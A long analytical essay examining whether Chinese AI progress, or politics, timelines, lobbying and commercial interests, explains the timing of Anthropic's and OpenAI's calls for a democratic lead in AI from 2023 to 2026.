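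If the figure describes what Anthropic believed at the time, it supports the driver account for 2025 but weakens it for earlier years. Anthropic would have thought the lead was about a year and a half when Amodei proposed the entente strategy, and probably when he and Pottinger wrote their op-ed. Amodei would have made his most ambitious case for a democratic lead while believing the lead was large.

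Clark's use of "temporarily" implies that by September 2025 Anthropic thought the American lead had recovered, yet the company did not relax its demands.

### The second half of 2025

Anthropic's rhetoric hardened in the second half of 2025, although the measured lag of Chinese models more than doubled. When the White House released its Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed much of it in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* but said strict export controls were still a crucial next step. In the September answers, Clark objected to a recent decision to license the H20 for sale to China. He wrote that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, and that selling them would "surrender America's most critical advantage" just before powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. But he also took DeepSeek's delay of its next major release, reportedly after it failed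 to train the model on Huawei's chips, as a sign that the existing controls were working.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from China and other unsupported regions, wherever in the world they operated. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives three main reasons: Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, the companies could build products for the military, and they could distill Claude to improve their own models. Only the last has much to do with how good Chinese models were becoming. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), the change could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. A company willing to give up sales on that scale probably believes its stated reasons,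 but we can't tell from the ban when Anthropic came to believe them.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, when the measured gap was near its widest since R1. In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He named no Chinese model. Most of his evidence was about Chinese weakness. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them. He also quoted Xi Jinping telling China's leaders in April to "face up to the gap".

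Chhabra cited a cyberattack to illustrate the danger. In September, Anthropic had detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attack is serious evidence about the Chinese state's intentions, but it isn't evidence of Chinese progress in AI, because the attackers used an American model.

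His requests went beyond those of March. He wanted the United States to block exports of H200-class chips, which are more powerful than the H20, and to persuade its allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. He also wanted the government to consider keeping Chinese companies from using any American developer's frontier models, as Anthropic's ban did for its own models.

The next escalation came in January 2026, as Washington moved to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), Amodei compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that he said in the same interview that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in chipmaking. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his essay from that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*,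 which describes China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it. He pointed to the combination of this capability with an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." China had been second for years, so describing it that way is not new evidence that the gap was closing.

The timing of these statements matches American decisions about chip sales better than it matches Chinese model releases. Anthropic objected when Washington licensed the H20, warned against H200 sales before Washington had decided on them, and objected again when the sales went ahead. People who think chips will decide the outcome would do this whether the gap between American and Chinese models was four months or nine.

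### Distillation and the problem of success

Anthropic's position on distillation changed more than almost any other part of its case. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled American models, and a week later he told ChinaTalk that he hadn't looked closely at the evidence. By December Chhabra was accusing Chinese labs of using distillation to "freeload" on American work and stay "right on our heels". In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek the same month.

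The closeness of Chinese models to the frontier seems to conflict with Anthropic's claims about how well export controls work. The alleged distillation and smuggling would explain how Chinese developers could get that close despite the controls. Both may well be happening on a large scale, and US security agencies made the same accusation that September.

But with this explanation, Anthropic can cite either outcome as support for tougher controls. It can say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, or that they have loopholes if the models catch up. A Chinese model that reached the frontier using only Chinese chips and no outputs from American models would be evidence against the policy.

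The new requests about distillation, however, do depend on Chinese progress, because the companies would have no reason to ask Congress for a law against copying if it produced only poor models. Here Chinese advances seem to have changed what both companies wanted from the government, though the advances that mattered went well beyond R1.

### *2028*, a call for urgency from a position of strength

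Anthropic set out its whole case on May 14, 2026, in a paper with two scenarios for 2028. *2028* (2026) describes American models as "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones and says the gap in computing power "appears to be widening". It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Even so, Anthropic wanted immediate action to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

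In the good scenario, the United States closes the loopholes and its models are one to two years ahead by 2028, so China does not match that year's American breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" and China puts them to use faster, which gives it military and economic advantages even though its models are weaker.

The capability gap in the bad scenario is almost the same as the one Anthropic described in May 2026. The paper therefore warns about what would happen as AI became far more powerful, even if the gap stayed roughly where it was. A constant gap becomes more dangerous as AI improves, because a few months' lead matters much more when models can find ways into power grids than when they mainly write emails.

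Anthropic attributed its urgency mainly to American progress. Its Claude Mythos Preview had helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. AI was also helping to build better AI, which could turn an advantage in computing power into a lasting lead.

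The lag on Epoch AI's index shrank from about nine months in December to five or six in April, which a supporter of the driver account could cite as evidence. Anthropic published its paper after the lag had shrunk and conceded in it that Chinese labs were "not far behind", but didn't present this as a change. It had made nearly the same requests in December, when the gap was wider. This is poor support for the idea that Anthropic's rhetoric intensifies as the gap narrows. It fits better with the company growing more insistent as it expects powerful AI to be nearer.

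Anthropic's argument still depends on China being close enough in AI to threaten the United States, as it had been since at least R1. If the best Chinese models were five years behind, nobody would need to act within a year to secure a 24-month lead.

The paper also returns to the 2023 idea of a lead that provides "breathing room". Anthropic warned that companies in a neck-and-neck race would skip safety measures and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also thought a large lead would improve the chances of productive talks with China about safety. Yet its three groups of requests concern chips, distillation and exports of American AI. None of them commits American companies to using any of the lead for safety, the purpose Amodei gave for a lead in 2023.

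### Kimi K3 and the months after

By July 2026, the month Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Anthropic was stressing a shrinking gap instead of American strength, so Chinese progress clearly affected how it presented its case. The gap itself may not have changed much, because the more careful estimate of K3's lag was close to the figure for Moonshot's previous model.

That September, Amodei called for a global slowdown. Chinese progress alone wouldn't explain this, because someone worried only about losing a close race would want American companies to speed up.

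OpenAI's broad policy statements were milder in 2026 than in early 2025. Neither Altman's principles nor the June policy agenda presents China as a rival. If Chinese progress were driving OpenAI's rhetoric, its language should have become sharper as the measured gap between Chinese and American models narrowed. The documents' focus on OpenAI's mission and the domestic economy may explain their tone, and the company was complaining about Chinese distillation elsewhere.

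### Whether R1 made the calls louder

The driver account also holds if R1 sharply strengthened an existing argument rather than creating it, and there is a reasonable case that it did. Between July 2023 and R1's release, Anthropic made three major public statements at step 2 or 3 of the scale. Between R1 and May 2026, it made at least 10, nearly four times as many per month. It had named no Chinese developer before R1, but afterward it tested DeepSeek's models and reported the results to Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) says Amodei publicly advocated technological sanctions on China "particularly after DeepSeek". Anthropic's estimate of the lead also fell from 18 months to six. Together, these changes make it plausible that R1 turned an occasional theme into a sustained campaign.

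The pace had already risen before R1, though. Two of Anthropic's three earlier statements came in the three and a half months before R1, close to the later monthly rate, although two statements are too few to establish a trend. A supporter of the driver account could reply that the op-ed with Pottinger followed V3 and the strong Chinese models of autumn 2024, so the count should start there. That would leave only the entente essay unexplained. OpenAI is harder to fit into this pattern because its campaign was well under way before R1, with four statements at step 2 or 3 in the previous six months.

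Some of the later statements were also responses to government requests. The White House asked for proposals, and congressional committees called Clark and Chhabra to testify at hearings about competition with China. Several of the written questions Clark answered in September were about DeepSeek. Other companies were making similar appeals to the new administration. Transformer describes a message in which the AI executive Alexandr Wang told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

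R1 seems to have increased the calls for a democratic lead partly because it drew public attention to the subject. Amodei said he wrote his essay in response to the public reaction, which he thought was excessive. He considered V3 the more important model, yet he published no essay about it in the month when few people outside the industry were paying attention.

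## Other explanations for the timing

R1 drew wide attention to Chinese AI in the same weeks that Donald Trump returned to office and OpenAI announced a $500 billion data-center project. OpenAI and Anthropic also expected AI to become very powerful within a few years, and they wanted things from the federal government, including electricity, contracts and, in OpenAI's case, protection from state regulation. Any of these could have led them to call for a democratic lead even if Chinese models had stopped improving.

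### Powerful AI within two years

Someone who thinks AI will soon decide which countries are strongest will care who leads when that happens, whatever the gap is today. If this belief explains the timing, the companies' calls for a lead should come with forecasts, grow more insistent as powerful AI gets closer, and depend little on how good Chinese models are at the time.

Anthropic's calls for a democratic lead usually come with forecasts. At the December 2025 Senate hearing, Chhabra (2025) predicted in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The Japan Times reported that, in a phone call days before the inauguration, Altman told Trump the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term.

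People can also worry about Chinese progress that hasn't happened yet. Clark thought Chinese researchers lacked only computing power, so anyone who agreed with him would expect strong Chinese models as soon as their developers had enough chips. This worry is easy to confuse with the driver account, because improving models are a good reason to expect better ones, but the dates help to separate the two. When Amodei asked the Senate in July 2023 to protect the American lead, no Chinese model that Epoch AI has scored had matched the original ChatGPT, so he was probably reacting to a forecast.

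Jeffrey Ding objects that the forecast date for transformative AI keeps moving. He says he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and compares it to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, "always two years away from being two years away". In ChinAI, he pointed out that Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's 2026 paper on two futures for AI had moved the date to 2028.

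Anthropic's statements since 2023 partly bear him out.

| Date | Source | What it expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei's testimony | AI that may be much better at science and engineering | 2025 or 2026 |
| January 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering | By 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay | World-transforming AI | Possibly 2028 |
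| May 2026 | Anthropic's paper | Breakthroughs that settle which countries lead | 2028 |

Over almost three years, the expected date in these forecasts stayed about two years away, although they describe different things and so aren't a single prediction that slipped. This weakens the argument that the nearness of powerful AI explains the timing. If it did, Anthropic's insistence should have stayed steady, but it grew.

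Anthropic's growing confidence that powerful AI would arrive soon can explain why it called more insistently for a democratic lead. Its forecast in March 2023 was cautious, but by January 2025 Amodei and Pottinger considered powerful AI likely within about two years. AI also improved greatly over this period, which gave Anthropic good reason to become more confident, even if its dates were too early.

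Ding's second objection is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. He studied more than ten technologies that, like electricity, have uses throughout the economy, and found that all took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He allows that AI might spread faster if it speeds up its own development. But he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, and for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work.

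The right policy depends on how soon AI will affect national power. If it takes ten years or more, chip controls may do more harm than good, because they push China to build its own chip industry and leave the United States with less influence over it later. If it takes two years, China has no time to build one. One reader replied to Ding that, apart from one sentence, he had dismissed the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself.

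Even if both objections are right, a belief in short timelines could still have caused the calls for a lead, since people act on the forecasts they believe, whether or not those are correct. Ding, however, suspects that Anthropic uses the short window as a tactic, to create a sense of emergency that serves its purposes. But Amodei appears to believe his forecasts, because he has also drawn conclusions from them that are inconvenient for a company in a race. In 2023 he told senators that a substantial slowdown might be necessary, and in September 2026 he called for a global one.

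Some experts also doubt that China is trying to reach AGI first. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the idea of a race between the two countries "powerful, yet misleading", because China's strategy prioritizes long-term development. Chan also testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China's approach is different, with companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba as partial exceptions. If they are right, the American companies may have feared a larger rival effort than actually existed. That fear would still be a cause of the rhetoric, but it would have little to do with the quality of Chinese models.

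### Washington's calendar

If politics explains the timing, the companies' statements should cluster around elections and government decisions, and their requests should change to suit whoever is in power.

The US government wanted to stay ahead of China in AI before either company argued for it in public. By the time it restricted chip sales in October 2022, its aims included building up American AI and limiting rivals' access to the infrastructure for training frontier models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account in which Biden administration officials said privately that they calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

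A company that came to Washington in 2023 therefore met officials who already held this view. That helps explain why Amodei used the argument with senators that July. But Altman named no rival in his written testimony to the same subcommittee ten weeks earlier. Both men faced the same political setting, so it can't explain why Anthropic made the argument a year before OpenAI.

Altman's op-ed of July 2024 appeared four days after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Nobody knew who the next president would be, and either party would welcome an appeal to beat authoritarian states. OpenAI's later statements followed the political calendar closely. It published its national security statement on the day of the White House memorandum that October, and Altman posted congratulations to Trump the day after the election. In a separate post that day, he called it "critically important" that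 the United States keep its lead in developing AI "with democratic values" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*). The Infrastructure Blueprint came out a week later.

On December 1, Altman told Fox Business that the United States needed the best AI infrastructure in the world to lead, and that he believed Trump would be "very good at that". In a phone call in January, he told Trump that AGI was coming during his presidency and that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers and reach AGI before Chinese competitors. According to The Japan Times, Altman was appealing to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal. DeepSeek had released V3 by then but not R1, and the newspaper's account of the call mentions no Chinese model.

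Politics explains the timing of these statements very well, but it is less useful for explaining the argument itself, which both parties liked. Biden said in his farewell address in January 2025 that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. At the Senate hearing where Altman testified that May, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes. A year later, Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found Republicans using the race to justify mining more coal and waiving environmental rules, while Democrats used it to criticize the Trump administration. The change of president had more effect on what the companies asked for. For example, Altman's op-ed had proposed new international bodies and a dialogue with China, but he mentioned neither in what he said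 to or about Trump that winter.

This explanation fits Anthropic less well after the election. In October 2025, critics were accusing the company of opposing the administration. Its chief executive responded with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which listed the company's points of agreement with Trump, including his efforts to expand the energy supply to win the AI race. A company under political attack has an obvious reason to talk about American leadership. But Amodei also repeated his objection to selling American chips to China, which the administration was preparing to allow. He would have left that out if he had only wanted to please the White House.

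The Decoder noted that Anthropic published its May 2026 paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports. These events explain why Anthropic chose that day, but not the paper's contents, most of which the company had been recommending since the previous December.

Anthropic's staff may also have brought politics into the company. Ding notes that Anthropic has hired several former Biden officials who helped shape AI policy. Amodei answers such complaints by saying that Anthropic has hired people from both parties and has former Trump officials on an advisory council. People who once worked on export controls could well have made Anthropic's proposals more detailed in 2025. But their hiring can't explain Amodei's testimony, which he gave a year and a half before Biden left office.

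### Data centers and defense contracts

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, published *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) on the day the op-ed appeared. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the safety part of Altman's plan "vaporware" and said that "he's just asking for investments that will benefit his business". Green-Lowe agreed that the country needed better cybersecurity and clear export controls. He was disappointed that the plan lacked the binding safety rules he wanted, but his description of Altman's requests is fair.

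If this explanation is right, a company should call for a democratic lead when it needs something the government can provide, and its requests should match its needs. OpenAI's requests did match. At Brookings in May 2024, Altman said energy for its chips was very hard to secure, and every policy document OpenAI published over the following year that reached step 3 asked for infrastructure. The rest of the industry was asking for infrastructure too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 68 lobbyists whose filings mentioned data centers in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025. In July 2025, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centers and promote exports of American AI, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*. OpenAI had asked for both, so it had little reason to change its argument.

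By 2026, people were also invoking the Chinese threat in local disputes over data centers, to answer objections that had nothing to do with how good Chinese models were. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* relays a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. It also describes a theory, which experts considered far-fetched, that Chinese propaganda was partly behind opposition to data centers. These examples are not evidence about OpenAI's own motives in 2024.

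Defense contracts came too late to have started the calls for a democratic lead. Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies through the data company Palantir, and OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril that December to work on defenses against drones. By the time of their companies' deals, Amodei had been calling for an American lead for 16 months and Altman for more than four. The companies may have hoped for such work earlier, and OpenAI's October statement on national security reads like preparation for it.

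The sums also make defense work an unlikely main motive. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement. Its yearly value was about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Amodei put at $7 billion that October. Anthropic was also offering Claude to the rest of the federal government for $1. Such deals may lead to larger ones or earn goodwill, but the data-center deal Altman described to Trump was 500 times the size of Anthropic's agreement, so if money explains OpenAI's timing, it was money for infrastructure.

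Some of the evidence about Anthropic counts against a financial motive. The company stopped serving Chinese-owned businesses in September 2025, which may have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, more than the defense agreement pays in a year. Amodei said Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to have done this, and that there were "risks we will not take, even if they would make money".

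Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, accuses Anthropic of a longer-term commercial plan to make its models look better by running down Chinese ones, use political power to weaken its rivals, and get the US government to help it sell abroad. As evidence, the newspaper says Anthropic charges two to three times as much as OpenAI for comparable work and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek, and was recruiting geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000. The newspaper has an interest in discrediting a company that wants tougher controls on China, but Anthropic's high prices do leave it vulnerable to much cheaper rivals.

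If the newspaper is right, though, Chinese progress is still the cause, because poor Chinese models would not threaten Anthropic's sales at any price. This would be a commercial version of the driver account, in which the threat is to Anthropic's business instead of to democracy. Like the ordinary version, it does not easily explain the calls made in 2023, when Chinese models were too weak to take many of Anthropic's customers.

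### Resistance to regulation

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation before the current AI boom. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" (U.S. Congress, 2025). A year later, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that people who worried about the size of American technology companies should remember that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, treats such remarks as early examples of the argument AI companies make today.

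Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and largely remains one. He says that many of the people promoting it stand to gain from investment or looser regulation, and that the race that does exist is mostly between American companies.

SB 1047, a California bill considered in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI opposed it in August, arguing that AI's importance for American competitiveness and national security called for federal rather than state rules. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom the same month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September.

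OpenAI's position fits the regulatory explanation, but its timing fits only partly. The legislature was considering the bill when Altman published his op-ed in July, and he no longer asked for the licensing he had suggested to senators in 2023. But none of the op-ed's four proposals concerned state law, and OpenAI did not cite the need for a democratic lead to seek an exemption from state rules until January 2025. Altman had also mentioned China as a risk of bad regulation in 2023, when he was asking for regulation. Avoiding rules therefore better explains how OpenAI came to use the argument than why it adopted it.

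OpenAI also had a political reason to stop asking for strict rules. JD Vance, then about to become vice president, suspected that large AI companies wanted regulation to keep out new competitors. Pringle reported that Altman replied in December 2024 that OpenAI had been "the little up-and-comer very recently", and that the country shouldn't do anything to impede smaller companies. By May 2025, he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

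Anthropic's record is much harder to explain by a wish to avoid regulation. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. It then supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. Amodei responded to the claim that such laws would hand China the lead by writing that the real danger to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves". He answered those who accused Anthropic of trying to hurt start-ups by saying that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

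Like OpenAI, Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard. But it has supported rules that bind it while arguing for a democratic lead, so it can't be making that argument to escape regulation.

Limiting chip exports to China, the policy Amodei prefers, also does little harm to Anthropic's business. At an event in September 2025, he said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, replied that spreading American technology around the world was also an opportunity. Cruz, speaking at the same event, wanted to put beating China ahead of regulating AI. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) presents these as disagreements about how to compete, but they also closely match the speakers' interests. AMD sells chips, whereas Anthropic only buys them, and export limits may leave more chips for American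 customers.

### Organizations that saw the same evidence

Every large American AI company could read the same Chinese papers and test the same Chinese models. If a particular Chinese advance had prompted the calls for a democratic lead, these companies should have started making those calls at about the same time.

The argument for staying ahead of China predates the Chinese language models that might have prompted the companies to make it. In March 2021, three months before Wu Dao 2.0 came out, the final report of Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI urged the United States to keep its lead, partly through export controls. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites an earlier criticism that the commission's technology executives had served their own industry by recommending government money for AI research infrastructure in the name of "democratizing"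 access. Altman's 2024 program, including its appeal to democracy, therefore had a precedent. This makes it less likely that a Chinese model gave either company the idea, but it doesn't explain why they waited two or three years.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also wrote about competition with China two days before Altman's op-ed, in a letter published on July 23, 2024 with the release of Llama 3.1. He argued that closing models to keep them from China would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. The best Chinese models at the time were level with GPT-4, which was sixteen months old, but an election was approaching and policymakers in Washington were debating open models. Zuckerberg had also been citing China since 2018, first to argue against breaking up Facebook and then to argue for open weights.

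Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had described the race as close since April 2023. On January 3, 2025, he published *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, in which he urged the incoming administration to help American companies win foreign markets before China did. Amodei and Pottinger's op-ed followed three days later, and OpenAI's Economic Blueprint a week after that. All three came soon after DeepSeek released V3, but they also came within the 17 days before a new president took office. The change of president seems to explain the timing better, because none of the three mentioned V3.

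The timing of a Google DeepMind post gives the driver account more support. On February 4, 2025, two weeks after R1's release, the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote a post saying that democracies should lead in AI development. That puts Google at step 2 when Chinese progress was most conspicuous. But the post accompanied a change to Google's principles that removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, so Google may have been reacting to R1, but it also had that change to defend. OpenAI had used the same idea in October 2024 to justify working with the military.

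These companies adopted the argument over more than 18 months, from Amodei's testimony to Hassabis's post. A single development in China would not easily explain so long a period. But some companies may have noticed Chinese progress sooner than others, and Amodei said that Anthropic had been watching DeepSeek for over a year.

The companies also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) made this point about the proposals they sent the White House in March 2025. Meta opposed export controls on open-weight models, saying the controls would help rivals such as China. Anthropic wanted controls on some model weights. Microsoft warned about China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, recommended that defense agencies use American AI, and described its investment in a cloud service for classified work. Each company's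 proposals for keeping America ahead fit closely with its existing business. This suggests that commercial interests influenced the companies' requests more than Chinese models did, though it doesn't show that they were insincere about wanting America to lead.

### What researchers have counted

A monthly count of each company's mentions of China would test explanations of the timing much better than a selection of statements. Nobody seems to have published one, so the case for or against each explanation rests on selected documents. Several researchers have counted related things.

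In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied all 10,068 responses to the White House's request for proposals. They read 45 closely and had a language model assign each response up to two of six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist" or "National Security Hawk". Two models they compared beforehand agreed on about 85 percent of the worldview assignments. They discarded 485 responses as frivolous or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, only 16 came from the largest technology companies and frontier labs. In their close reading, they described OpenAI as an accelerationist and Anthropic as a safety advocate and a national security hawk.

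These labels don't measure how often a company mentioned China. The instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase but assigned talk of a global AI race to national security hawks, so a company that mentioned China constantly could receive either label. All the responses also date from a few weeks after R1, so they can't show whether anyone's language had changed.

The best source on change over time is *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), which tracks how often certain words appeared each year in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. The nine words whose figures it reports don't include "China" or "democratic", but the figures are relevant to the suspicion that OpenAI talked about beating authoritarian states instead of talking about safety. References to safety rose from 64 in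 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, the year of Altman's op-ed. References to risk nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. These are raw totals, so some of the increase may only reflect OpenAI publishing more. Even so, the website shows no sign that talk of beating authoritarian states replaced talk of safety before 2025.

Two other studies are narrower. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) scored 14 texts by AI executives for excessive trust in technology. He found that such trust generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, and that the executives' scores also diverged. He chose the texts himself and did not set out to measure attitudes to China. Leach examined 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, including those where Altman and Amodei testified. She found that witnesses, most of them from the industry, made some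 alternatives to their preferred rules seem "anti-American". She looked for themes and did not track how they changed.

OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million. Both had hardly been present in Washington a few years earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

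OpenAI's lobbying spending grew almost sevenfold in the year before R1, the same year that Altman began to call publicly for a democratic lead. Anthropic's grew fastest in the year after R1, when it rose more than fourfold. The figures suggest that both companies increasingly talked about national leadership because they were talking to the government much more about everything. Anthropic's recent lobbying also covered military purchasing, an Energy Department research program and AI in health care. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which made its models unavailable for a time and gave it an urgent reason to negotiate.

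The filings can't show how much of this effort concerned China, because companies list many subjects together. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, cites a report from late 2024 on $60,000 that Microsoft paid to one lobbying firm. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, without indicating how much the lobbyists discussed each.
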